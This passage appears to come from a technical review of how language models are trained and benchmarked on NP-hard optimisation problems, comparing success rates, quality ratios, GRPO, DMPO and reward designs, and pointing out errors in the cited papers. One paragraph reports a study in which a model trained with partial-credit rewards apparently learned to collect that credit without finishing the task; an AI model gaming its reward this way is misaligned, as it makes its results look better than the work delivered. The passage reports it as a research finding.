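| Qwen2.5-7B, before this training | 29.6% | 14.6% | 49% |

Judged by SR alone, a small model trained for the test is the best in the table. Its lead of 1.6 points over o3 is small enough to be chance with 1,000 test instances, but o3's QR is 30 points higher. When the small model gives a valid answer, it is on average about half as good as the heuristic's by this ratio, while DeepSeek's answers reach 90%. (The abstract of *Forge* gives GPT-4o's scores as 29.6% and 14.6%, but in the paper's own results these belong to the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.)

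The overall scores also don't show the large differences between tasks. This table gives quality among valid solutions for the top three models in each of NP-Bench's five categories.

| Category | Trained Qwen2.5-7B | o3 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph (clique, independent set, colouring) | 31% | 89% | 91% |
| Schedule (meetings) | 51% | 95% | 92% |
| Partition (equal split) | 54% | 51% | 79% |
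| Selection (subset sum, set cover, knapsack) | 84% | almost 100% | 99% |
| Planning (travelling salesman, Hamiltonian cycle) | 29% | 88% | 88% |

The trained model does best on the selection tasks and worst on planning, even though 98.2% of its planning answers are valid. A model that learned only to visit every city once would also have a very high success rate but produce long tours.

The choice of average also matters. Each category contributes a fifth of the overall score, although the graph category contains three tasks and the partition category only one. DeepSeek and o3 are the two best models by QR, and DeepSeek ranks higher only because of the partition task, where o3 may have split the vertices almost arbitrarily. Over the other four categories, o3 averages 83% and DeepSeek 81%.

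MM-NP-Bench reports more recent results for 17 vision-language models that were not trained on the benchmark. The best, Gemini-3.0-Flash, has an SR of 70.1% and a QR of 59.5%, but its weakness differs by category. On the Constraint tasks, only 30.5% of its answers are valid, but those reach 94% of the heuristic's quality. On the tasks of finding a maximum clique or independent set, 89.0% of its answers are valid, but they reach only 58% of the heuristic's quality. To improve, the model would have to break fewer rules on the Constraint tasks and find larger sets on the clique and independent set tasks.

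### Newer models and stronger baselines

Later tests don't always find that models give valid answers more easily than good ones. Tso and colleagues at the company Haladir gave six models 200 problems in areas such as scheduling, routing and investment. The models had to answer directly, without running a solver. The researchers used answers from Gurobi, a commercial solver, as the reference and kept only problems where it could prove its answer was the best possible, so no model can truly beat this baseline. The table shows four of the six models, with SR multiplied by quality to make the result roughly comparable to a QR.

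| Model | SR | Quality among valid solutions | SR × quality | Within 0.1% of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 95.2% | 62% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 93.8% | 60% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 47% | 21.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 89.0% | 45% | 8.5% |

On ConstraintBench, the models often broke the rules, but their valid answers were close to the best possible. Newer models don't fully explain the difference from NP-Bench, because OpenAI's o4-mini also scored differently on MM-NP-Bench and ConstraintBench. Its SR was higher on MM-NP-Bench, at 60.2%, but the quality of its valid solutions was only 67%, compared with 89% on ConstraintBench, which uses a stronger baseline and a harsher formula. The types of problem must therefore account for much of the gap, along with MM-NP-Bench's use of pictures.

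The rules are probably part of the reason. Any order of the cities is a valid tour, however long, whereas a staff rota has to satisfy many conditions, which can rule out most of the bad answers along with some of the good ones. Tso and colleagues also warn against reading too much into high quality scores. On many problems, reaching 90 to 95% of the best value is easy once an answer is valid, but gaining the remaining few percent is hard.

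A stricter success rate counts only answers within 0.1% of the best value. In facility location, a model decides which sites to open and which customers each should serve, at the lowest total cost. GPT-5.2-pro gave valid answers to all 20 of these problems, but none was within 0.1% of the best. An answer that costs 0.2% too much and one that costs 50% too much both fail this test, but a quality ratio would distinguish them.

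Other recent tests require models to write programs instead of giving answers. In *FrontierOR* (2026), models write algorithms for large optimisation problems, which are compared with Gurobi programs that people have checked. The score combines solution quality with solving time, and the best model that wrote its program in one attempt reached 39%. A low score may mean poor solutions or slow code, so this 39% isn't comparable to a QR of 39%.

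*CommBench* (2026) tests code for communication between graphics processors, which isn't an NP-hard problem, but its main score has the same structure as QR. It multiplies the share of programs that pass by their average speed-up. GPT-5.5 leads with 57.4% × 0.813 = 0.467. Qwen3.7-Max has the fastest passing code of the seven models (a speed-up of 1.008), but only 26.7% of its programs pass, and it ranks sixth. The models' speed-ups differ by a factor of about 1.2 and their pass rates by a factor of almost 3, so the combined ranking mostly follows the pass rate.

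## What have the paired metrics shown in training runs?

Li and colleagues, who built MM-NP-Bench, used SR and QR to compare training algorithms as well as finished models. They trained models with GRPO, several related algorithms, and their own Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which they designed to prevent mode collapse. DMPO had the highest QR on both of their benchmarks, 3.8 points above GRPO on text problems and 4.7 points above on problems with pictures.

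### The training set-up

The text runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a version of Qwen2.5-7B for long inputs, and the picture runs from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which also accepts images. Each set of runs used 10,000 generated instances. Li and colleagues kept only instances that the base model solved between 5% and 80% of the time, so that training would produce some rewards from the start. Training lasted 250 iterations, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty.

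The reward was the answer's quality ratio (QR) plus 0.1 for following the required format. A tour 1.6 times as long as the heuristic's earned 0.725, and a tour that missed a city earned 0.1. Unlike a 0/1 reward, this one gives better valid answers a higher score, so Li and colleagues interpret a low QR as a sign that exploration has stopped.

### How DMPO works

DMPO keeps the GRPO loss and adds a term that compares two distributions over the eight answers in a group. Li and colleagues intended it as a practical substitute for minimising the forward KL.

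The calculation starts by giving each answer a target share based on its reward r_i:

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α).

It then measures how strongly the policy favours each answer, using φ_i, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. (A sum would make every long answer look far less likely than a short one.) The policy's shares are

q_i = exp(φ_i) / Σ_j exp(φ_j).

The added term is the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares,

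L_DM = (1/8) Σ_i (p_i − q_i)²,

and the full loss is the GRPO loss plus λ L_DM. The settings in the paper's appendix are λ = 2 and α = 1/15.

With α = 1/15, the target distribution is itself sharp. If two answers have rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, the difference in the exponent is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. Since exp(4.5) ≈ 90, the better answer gets about 99% of the target probability and the other about 1%. The split is close to even only when the rewards are close, as with 0.80 and 0.78, which get 57% and 43%.

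DMPO can therefore protect variety among answers of nearly equal quality. When all eight rewards are equal, GRPO does nothing, while the added term pulls the policy's shares towards one eighth each. But the target is divided among rollouts rather than modes, so if six of the eight answers are the same tour, that tour gets six eighths of the target.

Li and colleagues also claim that a perfect match would make the policy sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α). This doesn't follow, because q uses the average log-probability per token. For two 400-token answers, a ratio of 90 between their q values would mean a ratio of 90^400 between their actual probabilities. Sampled answers will rarely differ that much, so with unequal rewards the term mostly acts as a further push towards the best answer in the group. When the eight answers have similar values of φ, the term's gradient pushes each one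 in proportion to p_i − 1/8.

### Results on the two benchmarks

Among the algorithms in the table, GSPO and GPG are alternatives to GRPO, and ClipCov limits updates on certain tokens to preserve randomness. FlowRL uses a target based on rewards. The two Pass@K methods reward the policy when at least one of several answers succeeds.

| Training method | Text SR | Text QR | Picture SR | Picture QR |
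|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.4% | 40.1% | 55.7% | 38.4% |
| GSPO | 82.6% | 41.2% | 57.7% | 39.7% |
| GPG | 88.6% | 32.7% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| ClipCov | 87.2% | 41.3% | 56.4% | 38.3% |
| FlowRL | – | – | 58.6% | 38.9% |
| Pass@K (Meta's version) | – | – | 56.0% | 33.3% |
| Pass@K (ByteDance Seed's version) | – | – | 62.7% | 34.8% |
| DMPO | 83.3% | 43.9% | 61.9% | 43.1% |

On text problems, GRPO and DMPO give valid answers equally often, so DMPO's higher QR reflects better answers. On picture problems, DMPO also gives valid answers more often, which accounts for part of its gain. One of the Pass@K methods has a slightly higher SR than DMPO on picture problems, although Li and colleagues call DMPO's the highest.

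The scores by category show where the text gain comes from. Each cell gives SR and then QR.

| Text category | GRPO | GPG | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 93.7% / 30.5% | 92.7% / 23.5% | 85.3% / 25.6% |
| Schedule | 69.0% / 49.6% | 96.0% / 28.5% | 82.0% / 60.3% |
| Partition | 100% / 51.8% | 100% / 51.8% | 100% / 52.8% |
| Selection | 63.3% / 44.3% | 59.3% / 39.6% | 67.7% / 55.0% |
| Planning | 91.0% / 24.3% | 95.0% / 20.3% | 81.5% / 25.6% |

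DMPO's QR was 10.7 points higher than GRPO's in both the scheduling and selection categories, but 4.9 points lower on graph problems. Its lead was only 1.3 points in the planning category, which includes the travelling salesman problem, the paper's main example of a task that needs exploration, and 2.0 points in the corresponding picture category.

### The GPG pattern

Li and colleagues single out GPG as a case of severe mode collapse. On text problems, it has the highest SR and the lowest QR in the table. They infer that the policy learned to satisfy the rules and then stopped exploring for better answers.

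Most of GPG's higher SR and lower QR comes from one task, meeting scheduling, which makes up a fifth of the overall score. On that task, GPG's SR is 27 points above GRPO's and its QR is 21 points below. Over the other four categories, GPG's advantage in SR disappears, with an average of 86.8% against GRPO's 87.0%, and the gap in QR shrinks from 7.4 points to 3.9. On picture problems, which include no scheduling, GPG scores slightly below GRPO on both metrics.

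GPG may have reached a 96.0% success rate with only 28.5% solution quality by learning to produce short schedules, which are less likely to break a rule. *Forge*, by Li and colleagues, describes a task in which each test instance has eight to ten meetings and the aim is to maximise total attendance. A model may leave out meetings that it can't fit in, so a schedule with three meetings is valid as long as those three don't break any rules. If the heuristic places nine meetings of similar size, the three-meeting schedule scores about 33%.

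The comparison may not be fair to GPG either. *Forge* reports the same overall scores, 88.6% and 32.7%, for a GPG model trained on an easy-to-hard curriculum. The DMPO study reports that all its methods used identical training data and hyperparameters, and doesn't mention a curriculum. If the GPG scores come from the *Forge* run, GPG and DMPO differed in more than the algorithm.

### Training curves and other benchmarks

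In the picture runs, GRPO's reward stopped rising after about 100 iterations and ended near 0.75, while DMPO's kept rising and ended near 0.85. Li and colleagues call GRPO's plateau the signature of mode collapse. If nearly all answers had the right format, these rewards correspond to training QRs of about 65% for GRPO and 75% for DMPO, far above their test-set QRs of 38.4% and 43.1%.

GRPO's answers also shrank from about 600 tokens to fewer than 200, while DMPO's stayed near 400. A model that writes only 200 tokens has little room to compare alternatives before it answers, so the shorter answers could explain the plateau even if no modes were lost. The curves are consistent with both this explanation and mode collapse. DMPO's token entropy was also lower than GRPO's, which is unexpected for a method that preserves exploration.

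Li and colleagues then tested whether the picture training helped on seven visual reasoning benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 34.8%, the GRPO model 36.8% and the DMPO model 37.1%. DMPO's reported transfer gain of 2.3 points is relative to the untrained model, over which GRPO also gained 2.0 points. DMPO scored higher than GRPO on five benchmarks and lower on two, including WeMath, where it was 4.1 points behind. After Li and colleagues added 16,000 general visual reasoning problems to the training data, GRPO averaged 39.3% and DMPO 39.8%.

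Their mathematics result is larger, but it comes from direct training on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on about 46,000 problems, averaged 44.5% over six tests with DMPO and 42.5% with GRPO, and DMPO scored higher on all six. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the target at α = 1/15 gives every correct rollout an equal share and wrong ones almost nothing, so the argument that DMPO preserves variety is strongest in this setting. The tests measured accuracy but not how many ways of solving a problem the model kept.

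### Errors and missing checks

Li and colleagues give DMPO's success rate on text problems as 85.3% in one table and 83.3% in another. The five category scores average 83.3%, and 85.3% is the graph category's score, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

The table comparing variants of DMPO mixes the two benchmarks. Its scores for the untrained model and full DMPO come from text problems. Its GRPO scores come from picture problems, and the scores for the other two variants appear to as well. This makes full DMPO look 26 points better in success rate than the variants. The results on picture problems alone are as follows.

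| Training objective | SR | QR |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 55.7% | 38.4% |
| Distribution matching alone | 57.1% | 38.5% |
| Matching with Jensen-Shannon divergence | 57.4% | 38.6% |
| GRPO plus matching by squared error (full DMPO) | 61.9% | 43.1% |

Matching the target without GRPO does no better on QR than GRPO alone. Neither does matching by Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The QR gain appears only when squared-error matching is combined with GRPO, and the paper doesn't explain why the choice of measure matters so much.

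The main text's recommended settings (λ between 0.3 and 0.7, α between 0.8 and 1.2) also conflict with the appendix's (λ = 2, α = 1/15). These values of α give very different training targets. At α = 1, answers with rewards of 0.8 and 0.5 get target shares of 57% and 43%, compared with 99% and 1% at α = 1/15.

The appendix lists results for several values of α with λ = 2, again on picture problems.

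| α | Target share of a 0.8 answer beside a 0.5 answer | SR | QR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 82% | 58.1% | 42.0% |
| 1/10 | 95% | 62.6% | 43.2% |
| 1/15 | 98.9% | 61.9% | 43.1% |
| 1/20 | 99.8% | 55.6% | 38.2% |

Li and colleagues call 1/15 optimal, although 1/10 scores slightly higher on both metrics. The 4.9-point drop in QR between 1/15 and 1/20 is more worrying, because the two targets are nearly the same and the drop is larger than DMPO's whole advantage over GRPO. Either the method is very sensitive to α or results vary a lot between training runs. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so it can't rule out the second possibility. It also compares these settings on the same benchmark as the main results, which may have favoured DMPO over algorithms with standard settings.

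### Rewarding quality or only validity

In this line of work, changing the reward while keeping the same algorithm has had the clearest effect on QR. In *Forge*, Li and colleagues used GRPO with a curriculum to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M under three different rewards. The quality-aware reward gives a valid answer its ratio to the heuristic's value and an invalid answer −1.5, then adds +1 or −1 for format. The binary reward treats all valid answers alike, and the coarse reward leaves out the heuristic's value. The last column divides QR by SR.

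| Reward | SR | QR | Quality among valid solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.6% | 14.6% | 49% |
| Binary | 86.6% | 17.8% | 21% |
| Coarse | 76.2% | 25.6% | 34% |
| Quality-aware | 93.1% | 46.6% | 50% |

The binary reward almost tripled the share of valid answers but left QR nearly unchanged, because the valid answers were much worse on average. Some of that drop in quality may come from harder instances that the untrained model couldn't solve at all. Harder instances are less likely to explain the gap between the binary and quality-aware rewards, since the model trained with the quality-aware reward solved even more instances and its valid answers were still more than twice as good. The abstract reports an improvement of 28.8%, which is the difference in percentage points between QRs of 17.8% and 46.6%. The relative improvement is about 160%.

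*NP-ENGINE* reports a QR of 25.6%, the same as the coarse reward's, for a model trained only on the travelling salesman problem without the heuristic's value. Four of that model's five scores on outside benchmarks also match those in *Forge*'s binary row, so some rows may combine results from different runs. For the travelling salesman problem alone, including the heuristic's value helped only slightly, with QRs between 26.9% and 29.0% for the models that had it.

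The order of the training problems also mattered. GRPO with the quality-aware reward reached an SR of 80.8% and a QR of 37.4% without the curriculum, and adding the curriculum raised QR by 9.2 points. Plain GRPO with the curriculum also beat DMPO's 43.9% on the same text benchmark, although the runs used different rewards and amounts of data. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the curriculum added only 2.0 points over shuffled data.

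*Forge* also tests a model trained by imitation. Li and colleagues collected 10,000 answers from the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking, kept only those with a quality ratio above 0.5, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model had an SR of 56.8% and a QR of 43.0%, so its valid answers reached 76% of the heuristic's quality, compared with 50% after reinforcement learning. On graph problems, it gave valid answers only 35.0% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the reinforcement-learning model, but its QR was slightly higher, at 29.3% compared with 27.8%. Imitation lowered the average score on five outside benchmarks by 12.0 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3.2.

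### When graded rewards mislead

More detailed rewards don't always help. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to turn written optimisation problems into code for the Gurobi solver. Trained using GRPO with a binary reward, the model solved 109 of 248 test problems (44.0%). With partial credit for steps such as producing code that runs and satisfying some of the constraints, it solved 75 (30.2%). The paper suggests that the model learned to collect partial credit without finishing the task. A quality ratio differs from this kind of partial credit because it gives no reward for invalid answers.

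In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) identify two problems that arise even when the scores measure real quality. They trained models to write programs for 12 tasks from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, where the best possible score is usually unknown. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 programs, and each program ran on the same 10 hidden test cases.

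When the reward averages raw scores, a test case with scores in the thousands outweighs one with scores in the tens, a problem called "scale dominance". A quality ratio largely avoids this by dividing each score by a baseline, but it needs a heuristic for every task.

"Frequency dominance" is the feedback loop described earlier, in which a common mediocre answer gets a larger total upward push than a rare better one. Suppose a group of eight contains one answer with reward 1, five copies of an answer with reward 0.8, and two invalid answers with reward 0. The average reward is 0.625, so the best answer is 0.375 above average and each copy is 0.175 above. Together, the five copies get a push of 0.875, about 2.3 times that of the best answer.

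Lin and colleagues' method, RiVER, replaces scores with ranks. On each test case, the best program gets 1 and a failed one gets −1. The other valid programs get between 0.5 and −0.5 according to rank, and tied programs share their average rank, so two programs that tie for best get only 0.5 each. RiVER uses the average over the test cases directly as the GRPO advantage. In the group of eight, each copy of the mediocre answer would get 0.1, and the five together would get half the push of the best answer. DMPO reduces the imbalance less. Its formulas imply that the five copies together still get 1.6 times the push of the best answer, if the eight answers are about equally likely per token and GRPO averages over tokens as usual.

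Lin and colleagues compared several rewards on ALE-Bench, which rates models on past AtCoder Heuristic Contest problems, and on two benchmarks of ordinary programming problems with pass-or-fail tests. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Reward | ALE-Bench rating | LiveCodeBench v6 | USACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 845 | 49.2% | 40.4% |
| Raw score | 903 | 49.3% | 40.2% |
| 1 for the best program in the group, 0 for the rest | 926 | 49.0% | 41.2% |
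| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 49.1% | 39.7% |
| RiVER | 987 | 51.4% | 43.3% |

All the rewards raised the contest rating, but only RiVER also clearly improved both pass-or-fail scores. RiVER differs from evenly spaced ranks only in the extra weight it gives the best program, which added 27 rating points here and 31 for a second model, GLM-Z1-9B. A rating of 987 is still modest, since about three quarters of human contestants rank higher.

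On one contest problem, the untrained model grouped points by their position in the input list. After training on raw scores, it grouped them by distance from a fixed starting point. After RiVER training, it repeatedly added the point nearest to the current group, which made the connections shorter. Lin and colleagues didn't count how many different strategies each trained model still used, so their results support the claim that better-calibrated rewards lead to better programs but don't show whether those rewards preserve variety.

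## Does a high success rate with a low quality ratio prove collapse?

A high success rate (SR) with a low quality ratio (QR) does not prove mode collapse. Collapse can produce this pattern, but so can a policy that almost never gives the same answer twice. Li and colleagues treat the pattern as characteristic of collapse, interpreting it as a sign that the model has learned the rules of the problem but settled on a mediocre solution. They also treat better solutions as evidence of diversity. Their plain-language summary says that DMPO finds better solutions and preserves diversity, although their benchmarks measure only solution quality.

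### Four policies behind two scores

The table describes four policies on a travelling salesman instance where the heuristic finds the shortest tour, of length 100. All four policies always give a valid tour.

| What the policy returns | SR | QR | Best-of-8 quality | Different tours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same tour, length 200 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| One of 1,000 tours at random, all of length 200 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1,000 |
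| One tour of length 100 a quarter of the time, otherwise one of length 300 | 100% | 50% | 93% | 2 |
| Always the shortest tour, length 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Success rate (SR) and quality ratio (QR) are averages over single answers, so they don't depend on how often the policy repeats itself. Three very different policies can therefore get the same pair of scores.

Best-of-8 quality, the quality ratio of the best of eight sampled answers, identifies the policy that mixes a short tour with a long one. All eight samples miss the short tour with probability 0.75^8 ≈ 10%, so the policy's average score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 93%. But the metric can't distinguish the policy that repeats one mediocre tour from the policy that produces a thousand different mediocre tours, because the best of eight tours of length 200 still has length 200. Best-of-8 quality measures how much the answers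 differ in quality, so a policy with very few modes can score well, as the mixed policy does with only two tours.

These policies need different remedies. The mixed policy already produces the best tour, and a user who samples eight times will usually get it. The policy that repeats one mediocre tour may need to explore more. The policy with a thousand mediocre tours already explores widely, but it has to learn what makes a tour short. GRPO can't teach it that from its own samples, because they all earn the same reward.

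A policy that picks at random from all valid tours is about as far from collapse as possible. For 50 cities at random positions in a square, the average distance between two cities is about 0.52 times the side of the square, so a random tour is about 26 sides long. The shortest tour is typically about 5.7 sides long. The random policy therefore has an SR of 100% and a QR of about 22%, which would indicate severe collapse by Li and colleagues' rule.

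A fully collapsed policy can also score 100% on both SR and QR, like the one in the table that always returns the shortest tour. GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to such a collapse on graph colouring. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked it for eight answers to each of 128 problems at the third of their five difficulty levels. All 1,024 colourings were valid, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average, and 95.1% of pairs were repeats. All valid colourings are equally good in that test, so SR and QR would both be 100%.

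### More valid answers or better ones?

DMPO's QR could be higher because its solutions are better or only because more of them are valid, and dividing QR by SR separates the two. The quality columns below are calculated from Li and colleagues' published scores on picture problems, and Li and colleagues do not report these values themselves. Covering means vertex cover and dominating set, Partition means minimum and maximum cut, and Subgraph means clique and independent set.

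| Picture category | SR, GRPO | SR, DMPO | Quality among valid solutions, GRPO | Quality among valid solutions, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 54.5% | 62.5% | 39% | 50% |
| Covering | 18.0% | 25.5% | 98% | 87% |
| Partition | 87.0% | 98.5% | 77% | 74% |
| Subgraph | 68.0% | 72.0% | 97% | 94% |
| Path | 51.0% | 51.0% | 38% | 42% |
| Overall | 55.7% | 61.9% | 69% | 70% |

DMPO leads GRPO by 4.7 points in QR, and its higher SR alone would have produced 4.3 of those points if its valid answers had matched GRPO's in average quality. In three of the five categories, its valid answers were worse on average than GRPO's. On the Partition tasks, the whole gain came from having more valid answers, although Li and colleagues cite these tasks as a case where exploration finds more valid solutions and better ones. The clearest exception is the Constraint tasks, where quality among valid solutions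 rose from 39% to 50%.

DMPO's lower averages don't prove that it gives worse answers to the same problems. Out of 200 Covering instances, GRPO gave 36 valid answers and DMPO gave 51. If 36 of DMPO's answers were as good as GRPO's, the other 15 would have to average about 59% to produce the lower average. Those 15 could be instances that GRPO failed to solve. Comparing the models on the instances both solved would settle this.

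The two methods have almost the same SR on text problems, so DMPO's higher QR there does come from better answers. The next table shows the quality of valid solutions in each category, again calculated by dividing the published scores.

| Text category | Before training | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 28% | 33% | 30% |
| Schedule | 50% | 72% | 74% |
| Partition | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Selection | 57% | 70% | 81% |
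| Planning | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| Overall | 49% | 48% | 53% |

After GRPO, the model gave more valid answers, and quality rose in four of the five categories. The overall quality figure in the bottom row fell because the mix of solved problems changed. With each category weighted equally, graph and planning problems, the two categories with the lowest quality, supplied only about 10% of the model's valid answers before training and 44% after GRPO. A simple average of quality across the five categories rises from 43% to 51% with GRPO and 54% with DMPO. This reduces DMPO's advantage from about five points to three, and each method had only one reported run. On picture problems, the same kind of average puts GRPO slightly ahead of DMPO, at 70% against 69%.

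GRPO's results on pictures also fit poorly with the idea that it stops improving once its answers are valid. Li and colleagues give two sets of scores for the untrained model, with overall success rates of 30.5% and 36.6%, and label one of them with the name of a text-only model. Whichever set is right, GRPO raised quality among valid solutions in every category. On the Subgraph tasks, quality rose from 30% or 43%, depending on the set, to 97%. The supposed sign of collapse, a high success rate with low quality, was therefore stronger on those tasks before GRPO training than after it.

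### Cautious answers

A model can give mediocre solutions because they are safer. On the Covering tasks, ByteDance Seed's version of Pass@K training had an SR of 47.0% and a QR of 18.4%, and GRPO had 18.0% and 17.7%. The QRs are almost equal, but quality among valid solutions was 39% for the Pass@K model and 98% for the GRPO model. Adding possibly unnecessary vertices makes a cover more likely to be valid, but also larger. The Pass@K model may have done this more, and the GRPO model may have tried smaller sets that were more likely to be invalid. Neither pair of scores measures how many different covers a model would give for the same graph.

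Across all the picture problems, the two Pass@K methods had the lowest quality among valid solutions, at 56% and 59%, while the other six methods were between 66% and 70%. If low quality among valid solutions indicated collapse, the most collapsed models would be the ones trained with rewards designed to encourage varied attempts. That could be true, but these models may instead mix good and bad solutions, like the policy with a 50% QR and 93% best-of-8 quality.

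The same trade-off appears in graph colouring. In Li and colleagues' case study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct fell back on a safe colouring with many colours, while two other models kept trying to use fewer, overlooked mistakes in their earlier steps and gave neighbouring vertices the same colour.

*Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* shows the change in the answers themselves. The study first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate solvers, then applied a version of GRPO that rewards both validity and quality. One of its tasks is the orienteering problem, in which a traveller collects as much prize value as possible within a distance limit. After imitation alone, many answers went slightly over the limit. In a sample of these invalid answers, the average excess was 2.80%. After GRPO, the routes left an average of 194.7 units of the permitted distance unused, up from 31.7.

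The share of valid answers rose from 54% to 92%, and the average gap to the solver's value grew from 2.32% to 4.25%. According to the study, the gap grew mainly because the model solved more instances, not because it did worse on those it had already solved. The share of instances solved to within 1%, 5% or 10% of the solver's value didn't fall noticeably, as it might have if the model had started finding worse routes.

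### Missing skill

A model may also give poor solutions because it was never able to produce better ones. The same study tested general-purpose models on travelling salesman problems. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a valid tour 91% of the time, but with an average gap of 306%, making its tours about four times as long as the solver's. GPT-4o gave valid tours only 39% of the time, with a gap of 34%. These results don't show whether o3-mini repeats itself, because a model that visits the cities in an almost arbitrary order would get similar scores however varied its tours were.

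The 7-billion-parameter model did much better after it learned from solver solutions. Each cell gives the share of valid answers, then the average gap.

| Problem | Imitation only | Imitation, then GRPO | Best of eight answers after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 89%, 2.30% | 91%, 2.32% | 100%, 1.07% |
| Orienteering | 54%, 2.32% | 92%, 4.25% | 100%, 1.85% |
| Vehicle routing with capacity limits | 59%, 6.02% | 80%, 8.27% | 100%, 4.53% |
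| Job-shop scheduling | 100%, 11.01% | 100%, 10.94% | 100%, 8.20% |

Across all seven problem types, the best-of-eight gaps ranged from 1.03% to 8.20%. Most of the solution quality came from the earlier imitation learning, and GRPO mainly corrected invalid answers.

A travelling salesman gap of 2.32% corresponds to a ratio of about 98%. In Li and colleagues' text experiments, also with a Qwen2.5 model of about 7 billion parameters, valid planning answers reached only 27% of the heuristic's quality with GRPO and 31% with DMPO. Those scores include Hamiltonian cycle problems as well as tours, but they are closer to the 22% of random tours than to a good solver's results. Model size can't explain such low scores. One plausible explanation is that these models had never learned to build short tours, so reinforcement learning could only choose among the poor ones they already produced.

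The comparison is loose because the model in the imitation study had much more help. That study used 500,000 solved instances for each problem type, whereas Li and colleagues used 10,000 text instances across all ten tasks and no solver solutions. Its travelling salesman prompts also listed each city's two nearest neighbours and their distances, and the model wrote down the tour directly, without reasoning. The results show that a model of this size can learn the skill, but not that Li and colleagues' GRPO model lacked it, so missing skill remains an unproven alternative to collapse as the explanation.

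### Sixteen answers to each problem

Li and colleagues considered whether DMPO had simply collapsed onto a better solution. To test this, they took 1 to 16 samples for each picture problem and recorded how SR and QR changed. They argue that if a policy has collapsed, extra samples may still raise SR, but QR should soon level off because the samples are essentially the same solution.

GRPO's success rate rose from 54.7% with one sample to 96.0% with 16, while its quality ratio rose more gradually and levelled off at 51.9%. DMPO's success rate rose from 57.7% to 97.9%, and its quality ratio rose steadily from 25.9% to 58.3%. Li and colleagues call this strong evidence that DMPO keeps a broader set of good solutions.

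The steep rise in SR shows that GRPO's samples differ. A policy that gave only one answer per problem would be right every time or wrong every time, so its SR would stay at 54.7% for any number of samples. The largest possible gain from a single instance is about 0.78, which occurs when the model solves it 17% of the time. So to gain 41.3 points overall, GRPO would have to give both valid and invalid answers on at least 53% of the instances.

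A success rate that rises with more samples doesn't prove that the model's valid answers differ from one another. The GRPO-trained model might produce only one valid tour for each instance, with errors in nearly half of its samples. Its success rate would then rise with more samples even though the policy had collapsed onto one valid solution.

DMPO's QR also rises partly because more answers are valid and partly because the answers are better. Dividing QR by SR gives the quality among solved instances, which is 45% with one sample and 60% with 16. If quality had stayed at 45%, the higher SR alone would have raised QR to about 44%, which accounts for 18 of the 32 points gained. The remaining 14 points are evidence that extra samples from DMPO turn up better solutions. GRPO's quality among solved instances is 54% with 16 samples, so DMPO has an advantage in this test.

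However, the starting value casts doubt on the comparison. DMPO's QR with one sample is 25.9% in this test but 43.1% in the main results for the same benchmark. The SRs are much closer, at 57.7% and 61.9%, so most of the difference comes from the quality of valid answers, which is 45% in this test and 70% in the main results. Li and colleagues may have used other instances, another saved version of the model or different sampling settings, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the sampling test can't confirm the main results.

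QR can also keep rising as samples are added when a policy has only a few solutions. Suppose a policy has two tours for an instance, one with a ratio of 1 that it gives 5% of the time and one with a ratio of 0.3 that it gives the other 95%. The best ratio averages 34% with one sample and 69% with 16, and keeps rising with more. A policy that spreads over a thousand equally long tours would have a flat line from the start. The shape of the curve depends on how the scores are spread.

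Models trained with GRPO can also improve steadily with more samples. When the model trained by imitation and then GRPO drew 64 samples instead of 8 on the Taillard job-shop benchmark, its gap fell from 14.2% to 11.3% on problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, and from 23.3% to 20.0% on problems with 20 jobs and 20 machines. All these solutions were valid, so the gain came entirely from quality.

Li and colleagues could have tested variety more directly by counting how many of the valid answers to each instance were different. This would have required no further sampling, because they already had 16 answers to each instance and the verifier needed each complete solution to check it.

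### DMPO's lower entropy

Token entropy doesn't resolve the question. It was lower for DMPO than for GRPO, but Li and colleagues attribute GRPO's higher entropy to confusion in choosing tokens. They say DMPO has "structured diversity", meaning that it varies its reasoning strategies but carries each one out with confidence.

A policy can have low token entropy and still use several strategies. Suppose a model chooses one of six strategies with equal probability at the start of a 400-token answer and then writes with no further randomness. Its average token entropy is ln 6 / 400, or about 0.004. A model that always uses the same strategy but varies its wording could easily average 0.3. Length also affects the comparison, because the software averages entropy over tokens. A 400-token answer averaging 0.3 has more total entropy than a 200-token answer averaging 0.4, and DMPO's answers were about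 twice as long as GRPO's by the end of training.

But Li and colleagues didn't identify or count reasoning strategies, so structured diversity is a hypothesis. We would also expect lower entropy if DMPO had concentrated on fewer solutions, particularly since its target at α = 1/15 strongly favours the best answer in each group. GRPO's higher entropy might come partly from its larger share of failed answers, since failed answers had higher entropy than successful ones in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Entropy doesn't help to decide between these explanations if high entropy can mean confusion or exploration and low entropy can mean structured diversity or collapse.

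### What scores for single answers can establish

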